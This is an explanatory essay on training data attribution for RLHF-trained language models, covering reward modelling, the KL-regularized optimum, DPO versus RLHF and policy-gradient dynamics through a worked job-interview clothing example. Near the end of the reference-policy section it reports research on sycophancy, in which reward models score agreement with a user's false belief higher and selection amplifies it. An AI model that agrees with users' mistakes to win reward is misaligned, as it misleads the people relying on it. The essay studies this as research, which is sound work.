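# Explaining the outputs of RLHF-trained language models through their reward models' training data

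## From human comparisons to a chatbot's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Much of a chatbot's manner and some of its mistakes come from this procedure. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, one can ask which human choices led the reward model to score it highly. This is a problem in training data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to particular items in its training data.

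Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, describe a user who asks what to wear to a job interview at a local coffee shop. The user says the place is very relaxed, "but I want to appear professional". The chatbot suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose-fitting tee. To find the training data behind this answer, their method picks out, among others, a comparison about comfortable casual trousers. Bad answers were common when they trained small models (the largest had 7 billion parameters) in four settings. Between 24% and 29% of the responses to 500 held-out prompts fell below an acceptable standard. An off-the-shelf reward model scored the responses, and people set the cut-off after reading a sample of 50.

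Whether the trouser comparison is responsible for the chatbot's answer depends on how a comparison can affect an answer, and several stages of training lie between the two.

### The stages of training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

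In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the clearest account of the later stages. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. InstructGPT is old, but Zeng and colleagues give the same order of stages in October 2026.

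In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then starts from the SFT model, which also serves as the reference policy, and a penalty keeps the model being trained close to it.

A comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. About 40 contractors judged responses, mostly written by the SFT models, to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. This matters for tracing because every response appears in three to eight comparisons, so deleting one comparison leaves most of the contractor's opinion of that response in the data. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed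 roughly one label in four.

To build the reward model, the developers then take an SFT model, remove its final layer, and train it to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. So the network trained on the comparisons is separate from the one that generates the chatbot's answers, and the two may differ greatly in size.

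Reinforcement learning is the last stage. InstructGPT's developers used another 31,000 prompts for it, with no human labels. The policy samples a response (a rollout) to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage doesn't use the comparisons directly, so they affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

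### Why only reward gaps carry meaning

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests from 1952. Write y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the reward. Then

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, raters should be equally likely to pick either response. They should pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and 95% of the time with a gap of 3. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives the worth of each response with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment.

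Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable, or equivalently minimising the loss

L(r) = − average over all comparisons of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the sum used to compute this average if its gap is 3 in the right direction, 0.69 if there is no gap, and 3.05 if the gap is 3 in the wrong direction.

Now add to every reward some number f(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response. It could be +100 for every response to the interview question and −5 for every response to a question about tax. For any comparison,

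[ r(x, y⁺) + f(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + f(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the gaps between them nor the loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions that differ only by such constants equivalent, since no set of comparisons could distinguish them. Developers often choose a zero point for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. But they applied the same shift to every prompt, so the offset for each individual prompt remained undetermined.

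The comparisons can therefore help explain why the leggings answer scored 2 more than an answer recommending a plain shirt and dark trousers, but not why it received a reward of 4. Using the comparisons to explain a response's high reward requires an alternative response to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they sort good responses from bad. They subtract the reward of the SFT model's response to the same prompt from each reward.

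Even the gaps between scores can misrepresent the raters. Giving each response a single score assumes that preferences fit on one scale, but choices pooled from several people may not. Zeng and colleagues show this with an example of three raters, adapted here to clothes. One rater ranks leggings over a shirt over jeans, another ranks jeans over leggings over a shirt, and the third ranks a shirt over jeans over leggings. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer the shirt to jeans, two out of three prefer jeans to leggings, and two out of three prefer leggings to the shirt. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three outfits the same reward.

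### The reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where E is the average over training prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself samples, and π_ref is the reference policy. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL( π ‖ π_ref ) is the average, over the same prompts and responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the policy pays 2.3β whenever it produces that response. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it chase reward.

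Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data, so its scores become unreliable if the policy moves far from them. Second, without a penalty the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers. The arbitrary offset f(x) doesn't affect which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. In theory, the objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response depends on both its reward and its probability under the reference policy.

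Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. They used the exact solution in reverse, to write the reward gap between two responses in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. For one comparison this gives

− log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ).

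Training on this loss lets the comparisons change the policy directly, without rollouts or separate scores. But DPO and RLHF can produce different policies. Zeng and colleagues describe a toy case with three possible responses, one of which never appears in the comparisons and has zero probability under the reference policy. RLHF can never give that response any probability, whereas DPO can give it nearly all.

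### Where rewards come from in 2026

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media in September that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what each user seems to want, and rate and critique a set of generated replies. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, citing the same investigation, adds that a reviewer found the guidelines changeable and often self-contradictory, and that reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes. Labels produced this way would reflect the guidelines in force at the time as well as the raters' preferences.

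Training also uses signals other than these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on rewards from various sources, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025, these sources included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. An AI model can also rate responses, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the response's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically.

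For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs test cases. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and one that the program could not parse lost 2, with another point gained or lost for format. These checks don't produce good prose. A version of DeepSeek-R1 whose reinforcement learning used only such rules mixed languages in its answers, and its developers returned to fine-tuning and preferences for the final stages.

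Tracing an answer to comparisons can therefore explain only the part of the reward that comes from them. Advice on interview clothes has no answer key, so its reward would have to come from preferences or rubrics. If a rubric gave credit for a relaxed and friendly tone, the mention of leggings could have come from a line in that rubric and an AI judge's reading of it. A search through comparisons would then find only examples that resemble the answer but did not cause it.

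### What an explanation through data claims

Explaining a response through human comparisons means claiming that the response would have been less likely if certain comparisons had been absent or labelled differently. Let D be the full set of comparisons and S the subset offered as the explanation. In the case of removal, the claim is that a policy trained on D without S would give the response a substantially lower probability than a policy trained on all of D. A drop from 30% to 29% would explain very little. Relabelling the comparisons in S is a stronger intervention than removing them, because they then push the reward gap in the opposite direction.

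Such a claim requires two things to be true. The suspect comparisons must have raised the reward model's score for the leggings answer relative to other things the chatbot might have said, and reinforcement learning must have turned that gap into a higher probability of giving the answer. Liu and colleagues reason that the comparisons contribute to a high reward and that training maximises reward, so the comparisons contribute indirectly to the response. But evidence for one step is not evidence for the other. For example, a set of comparisons could widen the gap for a kind of answer that the policy almost never samples, in which case the policy might hardly change. The direct check is to remove the suspect comparisons and train again, which Liu and colleagues consider too expensive for routine use.

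The comparisons may also not be the cause of the answer. The pretraining text presumably contains a lot of casual fashion advice, and a demonstration in the SFT data could have taught the model to give such advice. If the reference policy already recommended leggings at the same rate, the comparisons at most failed to correct it. The prompts matter too. The developers may have included few prompts about interviews in reinforcement learning, and the user's prompt described a relaxed place full of students. Liu and colleagues also point out that a bad response can come from information missing from the comparisons. They study misleading data instead, which is reasonable because their method can only return comparisons that exist.

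Chance also affects which answer appears, because a policy samples its responses. A single transcript doesn't show whether an answer comes up one time in three or one time in three hundred. Running the same prompt a few hundred times through both the final policy and the SFT model would show roughly how often each gives that answer, and would take far less compute than retraining.

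## Does a likely response have a high reward?

Tracing a bad answer back to comparisons usually starts by inferring that the reward model scored the answer highly, because reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise reward. Liu and colleagues' method assumes this too. If the assumption is wrong for the leggings answer, there may be no comparisons that raised its reward. The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows when the inference holds.

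### Deriving the best policy

Take a single prompt x. The objective is then a sum over all possible responses,

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

and the probabilities π(y|x) must add up to 1. Raising the probability of one response y by a tiny amount changes J at the rate

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β.

At the best policy, π*, this rate is the same for every response. If it were higher for an answer recommending a shirt than for the leggings answer, moving a little probability from leggings to the shirt would increase J, so the policy could not be the best one. Write λ for the common rate and solve for the logarithm:

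log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y)/β − (λ + β)/β.

The last term doesn't depend on the response. Taking exponentials turns it into a constant factor, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 fixes that factor:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives this derivation and shows that the solution is unique because J is strictly concave, meaning that a blend of two different policies always achieves a higher J than the average of their separate values. Fan also interprets the formula as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, inferring a high reward from a high probability is the mistake of ignoring the prior.

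In logarithms the formula becomes

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. The reward determines how far a response's log-probability moves from its value under the base policy, so the final log-probability depends on both the reward and the base policy.

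### Three answers to the interview question

Suppose the reference policy gives only three answers to the question about interview clothes. It recommends leggings with probability 0.70, neat jeans with a blouse with probability 0.25, and a plain shirt with dark trousers with probability 0.05. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so it has learned to rank them as a sensible rater would.

With β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e², which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Their sum, Z(x), is 1.75, and dividing each by it gives the new probabilities. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are e⁰, e² and e⁴.

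| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leggings | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Neat jeans | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Plain shirt | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1 the lowest-scored answer, leggings, is still the most likely, even though the reward model learned the right lesson from the comparisons and the policy is the best possible one under the objective. The comparisons cut the rate of leggings recommendations from 70% to 40%, but someone who saw only the final chatbot might look for comparisons that favoured leggings.

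The average reward is higher under the best policy than under the reference policy. In the example, it rises from 0.35 under the reference policy to 0.81 at β = 1 and 1.38 at β = 0.5. So a response sampled at random from a trained chatbot probably has a higher reward than one sampled from the reference policy. But investigators start from bad responses, not random ones, and if the reward model is any good, bad responses are the most likely to have low rewards. Inferring that a response has a high reward because it is likely is therefore least reliable for the responses investigators want to explain.

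A rise or fall in a response's probability isn't a reliable guide to its reward either. A response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), a kind of average of the rewards that gives more weight to high ones as β shrinks. For the interview question, this threshold is 0.56 at β = 1 and 0.83 at β = 0.5. Once β drops below about 0.38, the threshold exceeds 1, the reward of the neat-jeans answer. That answer then becomes less likely than it was in the reference policy, even though its reward is well above the reference average of 0.35, because probability has shifted to the shirt answer.

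Comparing two responses removes this complication. For responses a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and so does the arbitrary offset f(x) that comparisons can't determine:

log( π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) ) = log( π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ) + [ r(x, a) − r(x, b) ] / β.

At β = 1, leggings start out 14 times as likely as the shirt and finish 1.9 times as likely. The logarithms of those two ratios differ by 2, which is the reward gap. An explanation through comparisons should account for this gap and the matching change in relative log-probability from the reference policy, not the raw probability of 0.40. If two responses have the same reward, their ratio doesn't change, and any preference the policy shows between them comes from the reference policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats equal rewards as a common case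 when a program checks the answers, because two correct solutions earn the same reward.

All of this depends on the form of the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also gives the solution for a penalty with the two policies swapped, β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ). The best policy is then β π_ref(y|x) / ( c(x) − r(x, y) ), where c(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the three answers would have probabilities of about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, so the shirt answer would be the most likely and the jeans answer would become less likely than before. An investigator needs to know which penalty the developers used before inferring rewards from changes in log-probability.

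### What Chen and colleagues measured

The example has three responses and a perfectly trained policy. Real training stops short of the optimum, so trained models may not rank responses as their comparisons do. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, May 2024) tested this on models that are now old. It measured ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This differs from the accuracy of the reward model, which might score every pair correctly while the policy ranks many of them the wrong way round.

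The tests used 1,000 examples from each of several common preference datasets and covered openly available models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most of the models had ranking accuracies below 60%. This is less bad than it sounds for UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four responses and a model had to rank all four correctly, which random guessing would do about 4% of the time.

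A low figure could mean that training failed, or that the objective never called for a better ranking. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues calculated what a perfectly trained model would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the Bradley–Terry model makes the reward gap log( α / (1 − α) ), and the ratio form of the optimum becomes

π*(y⁺|x) / π*(y⁻|x) = [ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] · [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β).

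The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons for which the right-hand side exceeds 1. It can be below 100% because a reference policy that strongly favours the rejected response can outweigh the raters' preference. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, four preference-tuned models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. The median idealized accuracy was between 73% and 99% over a range of values for β, so the models fell short of it by 19 to 59 percentage points.

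The size of that shortfall is hard to interpret. The formula requires the share of all raters who would prefer a response, but a small panel can be unanimous by chance. Unanimity makes the ratio infinite, so Chen and colleagues replaced a share of 1 with one slightly lower. Small panels can therefore push the idealized accuracy up towards 100%. The formula also assumes that the model trained on preferences like those in the test set. Many developers don't document their training data, as Chen and colleagues point out, so some of the shortfall may come from a difference in data.

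Their training experiment is more informative. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, three times each, and followed individual training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference policy had ranked wrongly. The loss fell anyway, mostly because the policy widened its margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Whether the final policy ranked a pair correctly depended largely on whether the reference policy had.

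They also proved a result that explains why the loss is such a poor guide to ranking. Let c be how much higher the reference policy's log-probability is for the rejected response than for the preferred one. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 to correct a pair with c = 10, and to 0.007 if c = 50. Training normally ends long before the loss on a pair with a large c gets that low.

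*Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists difficulty correcting wrong rankings as a known limitation of DPO. It also discusses variants designed to stop DPO from lowering the probability of the preferred response. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so both can fall while the loss improves. A drop in a response's probability during DPO training therefore doesn't show that the training comparisons counted against it.

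### The effect of response length

Much of the problem with ranking accuracy comes from length, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. If each token has a probability of about 0.6, a response 20 tokens longer than its rival is about 27,000 times less likely for that reason alone. If 73% of raters prefer the longer response and β is 0.1, the best possible policy multiplies the ratio in favour of the longer response by about 21,000, which still leaves it less likely than the shorter one. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer than rejected ones, which helps explain how four well-regarded chat models could score worse than chance.

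Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raises the accuracies above 50%. But chatbots don't sample from length-adjusted probabilities, so the adjusted accuracies don't describe their behaviour either.

A deeper difficulty is that exact wordings hardly matter to users. A chatbot can recommend a plain shirt in thousands of ways, each very unlikely, and a user cares how often it recommends one in any wording. A short, blunt answer about leggings could be more likely than any single answer about shirts even if the chatbot recommends shirts nine times out of ten. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) makes a related objection. Ranking accuracy gives equal weight to every pair in a dataset, including pairs of responses that the model would almost never write. The paper proves that only a form of win rate, which measures how often raters prefer the model's own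 responses to a rival's, accounts for both the preferences and how often the model gives each response.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can even move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues tracked both while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 of its responses. Both rose at first, but once the model had moved far enough from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

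The study is good evidence that the reference policy strongly influences which of two fixed texts a model assigns a higher probability, at least under DPO. It is much weaker evidence about which kinds of answer RLHF makes common. In the experiment that followed individual pairs, DPO rarely corrected rankings, but that experiment used a single dataset. PPO learns from the policy's own responses, so it may correct rankings at a different rate.

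### When DPO and RLHF agree

Many chat models learned from comparisons through DPO, so they have no separate reward model to examine. For these models, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) serves as the reward, up to an offset for each prompt. Whether an investigator can treat it as the reward that RLHF would have used depends on whether DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy.

Under ideal conditions, a likely response does have a high reward. Suppose a share α of the labels on a pair favours y⁺ and the rest favour y⁻. The expected DPO loss is then lowest when β times the change in the log-probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻ equals log( α / (1 − α) ), which is the Bradley–Terry reward gap. Chen and colleagues prove that perfect RLHF produces the same ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

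Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks every preferred response above the rejected one. In symbols, for every comparison,

log( π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) > −[ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ] / β.

In the interview example, the comparison between the shirt and the leggings violates this condition at β = 1 and satisfies it at β = 0.5. The condition correctly identifies when the best policy will rank the preferred response first, but it is less convincing as a condition for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent. The proof uses a label in one direction only, so DPO can always lower its loss by pushing the two responses further apart, and no finite ratio between their probabilities is optimal. This is also true at β = 0.5, where the condition holds. If instead 88% of the labels favour the shirt and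 12% favour the leggings, as a reward gap of 2 implies, DPO and RLHF share an optimum at both values of β.

One-sided labels are still a problem because most preference datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's. Such labels would also push an unrestricted reward model towards infinite gaps between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses. Real reward models have finite gaps because they score many similar responses with the same parameters and developers eventually stop training them. RLHF then weighs these gaps against the KL penalty, whereas DPO relies on early stopping to keep its probability ratios finite.

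Agreement also requires that the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and that both the reward model and the policy be flexible enough to represent the solution. The comparisons for each prompt must also link its responses into a connected network, as Yang and colleagues note, because otherwise they don't determine all the ratios. In Zeng and colleagues' toy case, for example, DPO gives nearly all the probability to a response that no comparison includes. Even if the two methods share an optimum, they can differ before they reach it. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate, while RLHF's objective is itself a form of win rate if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

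Yang and colleagues' measurements are useful even to someone who rejects their account of equivalence. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of comparisons violated the condition, so even perfect training would leave the rejected text more likely than the preferred one. The rewards shifted the relative log-probability by 0.20 on average, while the reference policy's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69. A shift of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies an average reward gap of only 0.02, at which raters would be nearly indifferent, so the small scale of the rewards may explain some of the violations. It can't explain all of them, because if the reference policy's gaps roughly follow a bell curve, more than a third of the pairs would still violate the condition with a reward gap of 1 on every pair. One would expect log-probability gaps in the dozens when whole responses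 differ in length and wording.

They then deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the comparisons. The violation rate rose to between 53% and 60%. DPO on the remaining comparisons, with their labels intact, produced models with length-controlled win rates of only 15% to 17%. An altered loss that pushes harder where the reference policy favours the rejected response reached 24% to 28% from the same starting points. Inspecting the comparisons used for DPO would not have shown why these models were bad.

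### Checking an answer against the reference policy

A practical check should count a kind of answer, such as any answer recommending leggings or similarly casual clothes, so that wording and length matter less. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the optimal policy implies for such counts. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that are of this kind. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and M₀ its average over the others. Then

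change in share = p (1 − p) (M₁ − M₀) / Z(x).

For leggings at β = 1, p is 0.70, M₁ is 1, M₀ is 3.50 and Z(x) is 1.75. The change is −0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40.

When β is large, the direction of the change depends only on whether responses of this kind have a higher average reward than the others. When β is small, a few very high scores can reverse it. Suppose 90% of casual answers score 0 and 10% score 4, while every other answer scores 0.5. Casual answers then average 0.4, which is lower, and at β = 10 the best policy gives them slightly less often. At β = 1 it gives them more often, because the few answers that score 4 make up most of M₁.

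Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses per prompt from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. This favours high-reward responses, as reinforcement learning does, but doesn't train the model. On the prompts where agreement scored higher, sycophancy increased with the number of samples, and on the others it decreased. The result supports using the reward gap to predict whether a behaviour will increase or decrease.

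For the interview question, an investigator could count the casual answers in samples from the reference policy and the final policy, and score the reference policy's samples with the reward model. With 400 samples from each policy and about 30% of the answers casual, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could be due to chance.

If casual answers became more common and also score higher than the alternatives, the policy probably learned them from the reward, and it makes sense to look for the comparisons that created the reward gap. If their share barely changed, the reference policy already gave them about as often, and their source probably lies in an earlier stage of training. Casual answers may also have become rarer but remained common, as in the example at β = 1. The comparisons then made them less likely, but not by enough to offset their high probability under the reference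 policy. A user would see the same bad advice in all three cases. An increase without a reward gap suggests another cause within reinforcement learning, such as a second source of reward or training on other prompts that carried over to this one.

Counting doesn't work for rare answers. If the reference policy recommends leggings once in a thousand tries, 400 samples will probably contain no examples. The investigator can instead compute the probabilities of an answer the final policy gave and an alternative, under both the reference and final policies. At the optimum, β times the change in the two answers' relative log-probability equals the difference in their rewards. A large mismatch means that training stopped well short of the optimum or that something other than this reward moved the policy. A high reward can also make a rare answer common. At β = 1, an answer with a reference probability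 of 0.001 and a reward 10 points above all the others would end up with a probability of 0.96.

The check requires the reference policy, and ideally the reward model, but outsiders rarely have either for a closed model. Even if an answer was "already there" when this round of reinforcement learning began, it may still have come from comparison data. Some developers train in several rounds and replace the reference policy between them, so a habit that came from the first round's comparisons will look inherited in the second. Others use the preferred responses from their comparisons as SFT data. The comparison about comfortable casual trousers could then have taught the chatbot to recommend leggings by imitation, before any reward model existed.

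## How reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-reward responses

In practice, training stops before it reaches the best policy under the RLHF objective, so a chatbot's answers also depend on the path training takes. Some high-reward answers barely become more probable during training, and others become common for reasons mostly unrelated to their own reward.

### One update

In the interview example, the policy recommends leggings with probability 0.70 (reward 0), neat jeans with probability 0.25 (reward 1) and a plain shirt with probability 0.05 (reward 2). Suppose it samples four rollouts, and three recommend leggings and one recommends jeans. The reward model scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1.

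The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect for this prompt. If the baseline is the average of the four scores, 0.25, each leggings answer comes out at −0.25 and the jeans answer at +0.75. These differences are called advantages. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · average over rollouts of [ r(x, y) − b(x) ] ∇ log π(y|x),

where b(x) is the baseline, η is the learning rate and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the response's log-probability fastest. Answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.

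The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, because ∇ log π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own samples, but it removes a lot of noise. If every answer about clothes scored between 100 and 102, an update without a baseline would strongly raise the probability of whichever answer the policy happened to sample. Subtracting a baseline also cancels the arbitrary offset f(x).

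The common algorithms choose the baseline differently. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. A good prediction here would be 0.35, the policy's average reward. ReMax, a method from 2023, has no value network and uses the reward of one extra response, generated by always taking the most likely next token. If that response recommends leggings, the baseline is 0, so the sampled leggings answers have an advantage of 0 and become less likely only because jeans answers become more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward over a group of responses to the same prompt and usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the advantages above into −0.58 and +1.73. If every response in the group has the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt.

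The algorithms also differ in how they limit changes to the policy. PPO reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates and tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the policy sampled it. Once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction indicated by the advantage, that token stops contributing to the update. GRPO uses the same clipping. ReMax makes a single update per batch and relies on a small learning rate and the KL penalty. In absolute terms, clipping limits rare tokens most, since a cap of 1.2 lets a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.6 but a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit, which was used to train Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

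### Why rare answers gain slowly

In the simplest possible policy, each response has one adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, the push on a response's logit is

π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − r̄ ],

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. For leggings this is 0.70 × (0 − 0.35) = −0.245, for jeans 0.25 × (1 − 0.35) = +0.163, and for the shirt 0.05 × (2 − 0.35) = +0.083. The shirt has the highest reward but gets half the push that jeans get, because the policy rarely recommends it.

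The next table repeats this average update with a step size of 1 and no KL penalty.

| Updates | Leggings | Neat jeans | Plain shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

A developer who stopped after eight updates would have a chatbot that mostly recommends jeans, although the reward model prefers the shirt. Anyone inferring rewards from changes in probability could also wrongly conclude that jeans have the higher reward, because over the first four updates they go from 5 times as likely as the shirt to nearly 7 times. The reward gap can be inferred from the change in relative log-probability only at the optimum. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the early shift towards jeans, because it has no effect on the first step, when the policy still equals the reference policy.

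Real updates use samples rather than averages, which puts rare answers at a further disadvantage. Four rollouts have an 81% chance of containing no shirt answer. If a prompt gets eight samples on each of six passes through the data, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of never appearing in those 48 rollouts. Training never directly reinforces a response that the policy never samples, whatever its reward.

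Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyses this one-logit policy and proves that, when two responses share the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely becomes increasingly likely relative to the other. At the optimum, their ratio would be the same as under the reference policy, so a preference can grow during training without a difference in reward, at least where the KL penalty is weak. Chance can also produce a preference. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, runs that started from the same policy, with two equally good responses equally likely, ended up favouring different ones. Geodesic notes that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. But if they do, the comparisons in the reward model's training data don't explain some habits, and training again with a different random seed would be the way to find out.

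### What a reward model needs besides accuracy

A reward gap can directly affect the policy only through responses the policy samples. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt (0.33 in the clothes example). They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound becomes ten times larger. Low variance makes the gradient small and, as the proof shows, keeps it from growing quickly, so training can't speed up enough to make up the lost time.

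Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose one reward model scores leggings, jeans and the shirt 1.98, 1.99 and 2.00, and gibberish −2. It ranks them all correctly, but the pushes are a hundred times smaller than before. Another scores the three garments 1, 0 and 4. It wrongly ranks leggings above jeans, but the push on the shirt is +0.155, nearly double the original. Razin and colleagues prove that, for the one-logit policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly, and that training can be fast even when the reward model misranks almost every pair, if it scores one good response far above the rest.

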